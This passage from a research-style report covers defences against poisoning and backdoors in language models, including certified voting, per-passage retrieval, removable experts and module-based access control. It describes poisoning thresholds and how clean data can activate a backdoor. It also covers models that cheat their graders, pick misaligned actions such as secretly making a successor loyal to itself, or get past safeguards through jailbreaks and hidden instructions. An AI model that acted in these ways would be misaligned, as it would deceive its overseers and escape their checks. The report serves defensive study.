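A developer could also assign whole sources to partitions. The guarantee would then depend on the number of corrupted sources instead of documents, so a website with a million poisoned pages would still control only one vote. This works only if the sources don't copy from one another and each covers enough topics for a model trained on it to vote sensibly. A model trained only on computer code, for example, would be little help in answering a question about bats.

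### Why free text is harder

Voting works less well when models write sentences. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, give two reasons. Changing one token changes the input for every later token, so a guarantee for the tenth token is of little use if an attacker can change the third. Models that give the same answer may also split their votes among its many possible wordings.

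Their system can have the models vote on each token, with every model continuing from the winning text. In a test with 20 versions of a one-billion-parameter model, each trained on a different part of a preference dataset, the part of a reply that an attacker could not alter averaged 6.1 tokens if the attacker changed one training example and half a token if the attacker changed nine. Protection against one particular harmful reply lasted longer, about 21 tokens with one changed example and 9 tokens with nine, because forcing exact words is harder than causing any change.

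The strongest result comes from a task close to classification, choosing among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 models for this task on 100 examples each. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 of the 50,000 examples to make the combined system call a different tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before this training. Running the 500 models one after another on a single graphics processor took 150 seconds per request, compared with 0.3 seconds for one model.

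All 500 models started from the same pretrained weights, so the guarantee covers only the examples used in fine-tuning. If somebody had planted a backdoor during pretraining, as Hu and colleagues did, all 500 models could have it.

### Answering from each passage separately

A similar defence works for text that a model retrieves while answering. Ordinary retrieval puts all the passages into one prompt, where a single bad passage can change the answer. In Fasolino's small study, the model adopted the false claim in 35.7% of cases with one corrupted passage, 54.0% with two and 72.0% with three.

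In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate the retrieved passages into groups and have the model answer from each group alone. In one version, software counts how many answers contain each keyword, discards the rare keywords, and gives the rest to the model to write a final answer. For example, a search about the invented Tarn virus might return ten passages, each in its own group. Six answers mention bats and one, from a planted page, mentions rats. If a keyword must appear in at least three answers, the software leaves "rats" out of the final prompt. Another version combines the groups' next-token probabilities at each step, which limits each group's influence because a probability can't exceed 1.

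Without an attack, this system answered 71% of questions about recent news correctly, compared with 69% for ordinary retrieval. For 38% of the questions, Xiang and colleagues could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote in a malicious passage. Their main tests allow one such passage among ten. Against two known kinds of attack, the attackers' success rate fell from over 90% to about 10%, so the system resisted these attacks much more often than could be proved. *PRA-RAG* (2026) extends the idea by combining results from several small subsets of the retrieved texts.

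These methods can't help when malicious passages outnumber the useful ones. A publisher that fills five of ten search results gets five chances to influence the count, unless the developer groups passages by publisher. If the model reads each passage separately, it may also be unable to answer a question that requires facts from two of them.

### What separable experts add

FlexOlmo, which gives each source a removable expert, has no comparable guarantee while all its experts are running. Its router blends the experts' outputs instead of counting votes, and it can give one expert most of the weight. A single poisoned expert may therefore control an answer.

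Its advantage is that the developer can switch off a suspect source and see what changes. For a request $x$ and a possible answer $y$, a simple measure is

$$\Delta = \ln p_{\text{on}}(y \mid x) - \ln p_{\text{off}}(y \mid x)$$

Suppose an agent gives a dangerous command a probability of 0.3 with a web forum's expert on and 0.0001 with it off. The log-probabilities differ by $\ln 3000$, or about 8, which is strong evidence that the forum is the source. This comparison requires no search through the training documents.

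A large difference doesn't prove that a source is poisoned, though. The newsletter is the only source that reports how many bats had the Tarn virus, so excluding it would also make a large difference. A person still has to judge whether the answer is wrong. If two sources contain the same poisoned content, excluding just one may not reveal the problem, because the other is still in place.

The comparison can also reveal a problem only if the request contains the trigger, and ordinary tests can easily miss it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behaviour. The model gave misaligned answers to standard questions only 0.1% of the time, but substantially more often on two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data. A developer could instead compare both versions of a model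 on live requests and hold back any command on which they disagree, which would roughly double the computation.

Once someone finds poison in a source, deleting the expert trained on that source also removes any poison from it that nobody found. Unlearning instead requires a list of documents to forget, and *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) points out that developers can often identify only some of the poisoned data. Even full retraining then fails, because the documents they missed reintroduce the trigger. *MUBox* (2025) finds that unlearning gives uneven results on image classifiers even when the developer knows all the poisoned examples. A developer can delete an expert immediately and investigate afterwards. If an attacker scattered 250 documents across fifty websites, however, there may be no single source worth withdrawing.

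### What withdrawal leaves behind

Removing a source can't undo what the model did while the source was active. An agent that ran the attacker's script has already given the attacker access to the computer, and any faulty code it wrote may be in other people's software.

The model's outputs may also have been used to train other experts or later models. Filtering those outputs for bad content may not be enough, because a model can pass on a trait through seemingly unrelated text, such as lists of numbers, when another model that started from the same weights trains on it. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. FlexOlmo's experts all start from the same public model, so they may be particularly exposed if one trains on another's output. *Defense via Consensus* (2026) proposes learning from several teacher models as a defence.

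### Dispositions learned from training text

A source can also change a model's behaviour when no attacker is involved. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether stories and articles about badly behaved AI make models behave badly. They compared 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on 550 billion tokens. For two of the models, they added about 1% more data in the form of invented documents. In the test questions, the model chooses between an acceptable action and a misaligned one, such as secretly making a successor model loyal to itself.

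| Training data | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% |
| Invented documents about misaligned AI added | 51% |
| Invented documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% |

The second row approximates a never-saw model for a disposition. Excluding the discussion of AI removed about a third of the misaligned choices, so this text affects behaviour. Adding good examples reduced misaligned choices much more than exclusion did. The invented documents covered situations like those in the questions, which could have inflated the last figure. But misaligned choices also fell from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions with no matching documents.

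After identical post-training and with a prompt asking for good behaviour, the model with the good examples still chose the misaligned action less often than the ordinary model (9% of the time, compared with 34%). The model with extra documents about misaligned AI was also less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that training on more bad behaviour early may make that behaviour easier to correct in post-training. Excluding a bad source could therefore make a model more misaligned after post-training.

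These are multiple-choice answers from fairly small models and may not predict what an agent would do. Tice and colleagues also removed the text before training, so their experiment doesn't show whether switching off a module later would have the same effect.

### When clean data activates the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues show that a doubtful source can be dangerous even when a model trained on it alone behaves normally. They told a model to answer in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the original model, fine-tuned only on these lists, never answered in German.

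They then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. The copy trained on both sets answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never on the control prompts. Neither training longer on the original 5,000 lists nor replacing the clean lists with general instruction data had this effect.

Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. It tends to attribute German to the task, which is absent from ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

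$$L = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q\,n_c)}$$

where $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ measures how similar the two tasks are, from 0 to 1. The constants $a$ and $c$ represent the model's resistance to blaming the task and the name. With their illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give $L = 0.03$. Adding 100,000 clean examples of the same task raises it to 0.76.

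The effect also appears with harmful behaviour. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating, all with a prompt that asked it only to pass the grading script. Under that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean answers under a normal prompt, the rate rose to 15.7% under the grading-script prompt and was 4.5% under the normal prompt.

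A developer therefore can't always judge one source without the others. Removing either the poisoned lists or the clean ones makes the backdoor disappear, so a developer who compared the model with and without each source would blame both. Reading the data may not help much either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen (2026) finds that an AI system can predict misalignment from a dataset better than chance, but not yet reliably enough to guide data selection.

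Training a separate expert on each source should prevent clean text in one source from activating poison in another, as long as nobody later trains the merged model on all the sources. Clarke and colleagues did not test this. In their language experiments, they only fine-tuned two small models, so the effect may differ in pretraining.

### Has anyone tested source exclusion against poison?

No published experiment seems to have planted a backdoor in one source, switched off that source's expert, and checked whether the backdoor disappeared. The basic version of FlexOlmo guarantees complete removal, so switching off the expert would remove the backdoor too. The outcome is less certain for GRAM, because its core learns from about half of each module's text. If an attacker planted 250 documents in that text, around 125 would reach the core. Souly and colleagues found that 100 poisoned documents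 were too few to create a backdoor and 250 were enough, so 125 falls in the range they leave uncertain.

The closest test is by Ward and colleagues, who removed a learned behaviour instead of a source. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on records of coding agents, half of which showed an agent cheating its grader. They labelled a fifth of the cheating records and let those change only a removable set of weights. After they deleted these weights, the model did not cheat on any of 99 new tasks, even when the prompt told it to. A model trained without the cheating records still cheated on about 30% of the tasks when given the same prompt.

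This removed too much compared with a model that never saw the data, although a developer worried about cheating might not mind. Each method had only one training run. The researchers also labeled a random selection of the cheating records, whereas an attacker would try to write documents that the labels miss.

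## What would it take to use exclusion as an access control?

A developer can delete a poisoned source for everyone because nobody needs it. But some people have good reasons to use material on a hazardous subject, so the developer has to decide who they are, give them the module, and keep it from everyone else.

Suppose a company trains a model with modules like GRAM's and has to serve a virologist at a hospital, a security firm that tests its clients' networks by attacking them, and an anonymous user of a free website.

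### One deployment from start to finish

The company starts by choosing subjects. It picks virology, exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a software flaw) and nuclear physics, and plans these profiles:

| User | Virology | Exploit development | Nuclear physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous user | Off | Off | Off |
| Hospital virologist | On | Off | Off |
| Security firm | Off | On | Off |

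This choice is hard to correct because the modules get their contents during pretraining. A classifier that screens requests is much easier to adjust. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, it deliberately diverted almost all biology questions to a weaker model. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes rewriting the classifier's rules over several weeks, which cut these diversions by about 85%. A company that had defined its virology module too broadly would have to pretrain again.

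Narrower modules make it easier to change a policy later. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the next version of the model may look for software vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. A company with a single module for all of cybersecurity couldn't allow one without the other. But many security papers teach both skills, so narrower modules also make the training data harder to label.

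The next step is labelling, which needs a classifier cheap enough to run on the whole corpus. Anthropic compared several classifiers for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best one used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.96. It was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so Anthropic used a much smaller model that scored 0.94. The company in the example has a harder task, since its classifier must also identify each document's module.

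One pretraining run produces all the profiles. In the 800-million-parameter version of GRAM, each module had 49.2 million parameters, about 6% of the model's size. Turning the pretrained model into an assistant is the least understood step, because nobody knows whether the modules stay separate during post-training.

Testing has to cover three claims that *Policy-Masked Private Experts* (2026) separates: that a restricted module takes no part in the computation when access is denied, that its training changed nothing else, and that it makes the model better at the intended tasks. The third can be false even if the access boundary works perfectly. For example, a module might predict virology papers well but give a virologist poor advice about an experiment.

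The anonymous profile needs a separate check for made-up answers. A model that never learned virology may not detect the gap, and it could make up an answer to a patient's question. The company should tell users which subjects are excluded or send questions about them elsewhere.

#### Deciding who gets which module

Existing programmes show what the vetting could involve. Under OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*, the hospital would have to prove its identity and describe a research purpose that fits its mission. It would also have to name someone responsible for monitoring insider threats and report any suspected misuse within 24 hours.

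For the security firm, the closest match is the Red Team tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which allows up to 75 users per organisation. The firm can qualify with a recognised testing accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. It must also attest to security measures such as background checks and organisation-controlled devices. This approval covers work on the firm's own systems. To work for clients, the firm needs a second approval, usually on the condition that clients receive finished reports and never prompt the model themselves.

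#### Serving, logging and withdrawal

On each request, the server looks up the account's profile and sets the switches, so one copy of the weights could handle all three users at once. The server must not reuse saved computations from the virologist's session in an anonymous one, because they may contain information from the virology module.

The company could also leave the virology module off until the virologist asks for it. OpenAI does something similar in Daybreak, its cybersecurity programme. After approval, an administrator still has to enable the access, and it must then be on for the particular request. This limits what a careless user or a hijacked session can do.

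The log should record the account, the request and the switch settings, and attested hardware could confirm the settings. Authorised users need the closest monitoring because they have access to the hazardous knowledge. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to vetted users and requires 30 days of data retention by default, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Modules might make monitoring more informative. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising a module's strength from zero to one restores the model's knowledge of that module's subject without affecting general performance. Nardo suggests using such partial settings to see how much an answer depends on the restricted knowledge.

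To withdraw access, the company changes the account's profile, and the next request runs without the module. It can't take back answers the user has already saved.

### How the alternatives compare

| Safeguard | Cost to the developer | Resistance to jailbreaks | Loss for legitimate users | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Low, but repeated for every release | Weak, since the knowledge remains | Some harmless requests refused | Easily undone |
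| Input and output classifiers | An extra check on every request | Depends on finding and closing gaps | Harmless requests blocked near the boundary | Still work on the provider's servers |
| Separately filtered models | One pretraining run per profile | No stored knowledge to unlock if filtering was thorough | Weaker in neighbouring subjects | Knowledge returns slowly |
| One adapter per subject | One run plus short extra training | Like filtering when the adapter is off | Like filtering; several adapters together work badly | Like filtering in small tests |
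| Removable modules | One run with changes throughout | Close to filtering when the module is off | Close to filtering; most combinations untested | Close to filtering in small tests |

For the three users in the example, adapters may be the better choice, because none of them needs two subjects at once. Modules become more attractive when many labels are missing or customers want several subjects together. Both designs need about as much training compute as one ordinary model and add at most 10% to the active parameters in the feed-forward layers.

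A module resists jailbreaks only while it is off. If someone steals the virologist's password, or hides instructions in a document that the virologist's assistant reads, the module is already on. Only refusals and classifiers then protect against misuse of the knowledge, so the company needs them as well as the modules.

Some capabilities may be impossible to confine to a module. In June 2026, the US government restricted access to Fable 5 after Amazon researchers bypassed its safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since trained a classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules*. Excluding a module of security papers might not have stopped the researchers, because finding vulnerabilities depends heavily on understanding code, which ordinary programmers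 also need the model to do.

Classifiers measurably reduce performance for legitimate users. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, Fable scored 55.8% and Mythos 60.9%. Fable scored lower partly because its safeguards passed some tasks to an older model. GRAM has no comparable figure, since its published results measure only how well it predicts text. The closest evidence comes from REX, where removing hazardous biology lowered scores on neighbouring subjects by about 20 points. If GRAM had a similar effect, a medical student might prefer a classifier that occasionally flags a harmless question.

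### What developers do in late 2026

Anthropic helped develop GRAM, but it writes in *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, published with the research, that it is not sure it will ever apply the method to its production models. It has also pretrained pairs of models to measure the effect of filtering out weapons-related text. O'Brien and colleagues built their filtered models for research too.

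The companies' access programmes mostly change the safeguards around a model. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, and only vetted organisations can use Mythos. The virologist would apply through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program and the security firm through its cyber programme. The anonymous user would get the same weights behind stricter classifiers. If that user jailbroke the model, they could therefore reach knowledge that removing a module would have taken away.

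OpenAI uses both relaxed safeguards and separate models. Its approach to cybersecurity shifted in April 2026 from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them, as Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported. Daybreak now has two tiers:

- **Blue** is open to individuals and organisations. It reduces refusals on some general models, but GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards.
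- **Red** is for approved organisations. It reduces refusals on GPT-6.2 Astra too and gives access to a specialised cybersecurity model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The newer GPT-6 Cyber needs another approval.

Vetted organisations can apply to use OpenAI's general models for legitimate biology research. A more capable specialised model has been available to eligible organisations worldwide since September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

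Current tiered-access programmes can already vary access by subject to some extent. Anthropic's life sciences programme, for example, relaxes the safeguards for professional biology and leaves the others in place, much like the virologist's row in the example. Roland and colleagues criticise tiered access as too coarse because a user gets either every capability or a weaker model across the board, but that is less true of these programmes. The main advantage of modules over them is therefore that the restricted knowledge is harder to reach.

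### Released and stolen weights

The company can't enforce a switch setting once it publishes the weights, so it has to delete the modules first and release only the core, as Roland and colleagues suggest. The public then permanently gets the same profile as an anonymous user. Whether that is safe depends on how much hazardous knowledge reached the core and how easily fine-tuning restores the rest. If the labels are reliable, a base model trained without the hazardous text is safer to release, because GRAM's core learns from some of that text by design.

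The hospital may want to run the model on its own computers to protect patient data. The company would then have to send the hospital the virology module. At two bytes per parameter, a module from the 800-million-parameter experiment takes up about 100 megabytes, so one employee could copy it easily. Anyone with the module and the public core could combine them. The company could no longer log requests or withdraw access, except by contract.

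*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing all the weights but locking some capabilities behind a secret key. Authorised users unlock them by using the key to rearrange a small part of the network. This would let the hospital run the model locally. But every downloaded copy contains the restricted knowledge, so protection depends on the key staying secret and on nobody finding another way to unlock that knowledge. If the key leaked, the developer couldn't lock those copies again.

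Theft raises a similar problem for a model that the company never releases. Anyone who steals the core and all the modules has the unrestricted model, regardless of how the switches were set. The company could serve anonymous users from machines that hold only the core, so a break-in there would expose less. But it would then lose some of the savings from serving everyone with one set of weights, and the machines with the modules would still need the strongest protection.

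### Objections and replies

Roland and colleagues expect that using GRAM in production would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid. Developers would still need refusals and classifiers, so modules would be extra work. The best argument for adding them is that the classifiers could be less strict for anonymous users if the model had little hazardous knowledge to reveal. This could save legitimate users a lot of frustration, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

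**The wrong person will get access.** Modules can't correct a bad identity check, but they can limit the damage, because a thief with the virologist's password gets virology but not exploit development. This limit fails if authorised users work together. Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) point out in *Capability-Gated Language Models* that users who pool their outputs have the combined reach of all their profiles. For example, the virologist and an employee of the security firm could get both subjects by sharing answers. A provider therefore needs to consider which groups of users could plausibly cooperate.

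**Defenders need access to the hazardous subjects.** Security staff study attacks to stop them, and scientists have to grow a virus to make a live vaccine against it. At first, the company won't know who many of these people are. OpenAI acknowledges in *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers. Fast vetting helps, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days on applications for its basic cyber tier, which is open to individual researchers and volunteer software maintainers.

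Modules are a poor way to screen users by purpose, though, because an account either has access to a module or doesn't. A classifier can at least evaluate the request. The company should therefore reserve modules for knowledge that few defenders need, and use classifiers for the rest.

**Combined profiles may behave unexpectedly.** If the security firm wins a contract with a vaccine maker, it might ask for virology as well as exploit development. The published tests of GRAM don't cover profiles with two modules. Results from another design show why each combination needs its own test.

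Vanagas and colleagues used a least-privilege model with 84 adjustable parts and ten levels for each. A profile sets a level for every part. To apply two profiles' restrictions at once, the system takes the lower level at each part $k$:

$$c_{\text{both}}(k) = \min\{c_1(k),\,c_2(k)\}$$

On new test questions, combining two profiles' restrictions usually suppressed the hazardous subjects more, but it could damage general abilities even when neither profile did so alone. Suppose the model scores the right answer to a harmless question 3 points above the wrong one, and each profile reduces that margin by 2. Either profile alone leaves a margin of 1, so the model still answers correctly, but both together reduce it to −1, and the model answers incorrectly. Vanagas and colleagues prove that the losses from separate profiles put no limit on the loss from combining them.

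They also found that profiles looked much better on the questions used to select them. On new questions, suppression fell by at least half, and the profile meant to suppress cybersecurity no longer did so. The company should test every profile it sells on questions that played no part in choosing it. Three modules give only eight profiles, so it could test them all. One module for each of the 15 categories of dangerous knowledge that Nardo lists would give 32,768 profiles, so the company would have to offer a short list of tested ones.

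### Legal orders and safety commitments

In June, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The order covered whole models, so switching off a module would not have satisfied it. If the government had restricted only a particular capability, a company with a modular model could have switched off the relevant module and kept the rest of the service running. It would have needed good evidence that the capability was confined to that module.

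Modules could also help a developer meet its own safety commitments. Anthropic tests new models against the risk tiers in its Responsible Scaling Policy. It found that Mythos 5.1 did not reach the next tier for chemical and biological weapons, but it still restricted access to the model's research biology capabilities. A developer with modules could test the core as a separate model and might justify lighter restrictions for anonymous users, but the developer would have to judge the risk of theft by the complete set of weights.

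To enforce licences and consent, the removable part of the model has to correspond to a source instead of a subject. If a publisher's licence ends, deleting the FlexOlmo expert trained on its archive is better evidence that the developer has stopped using the archive than adding an output filter. The deletion doesn't show whether the earlier training was lawful.

A more modest use of exclusion is to help customers and providers carry out their contracts. Under OpenAI's biology terms, a customer must report unauthorised access within 24 hours. If somebody at the hospital misused the virologist's account, a log of switch settings would help the hospital and the provider work out which answers could have drawn on the virology module.
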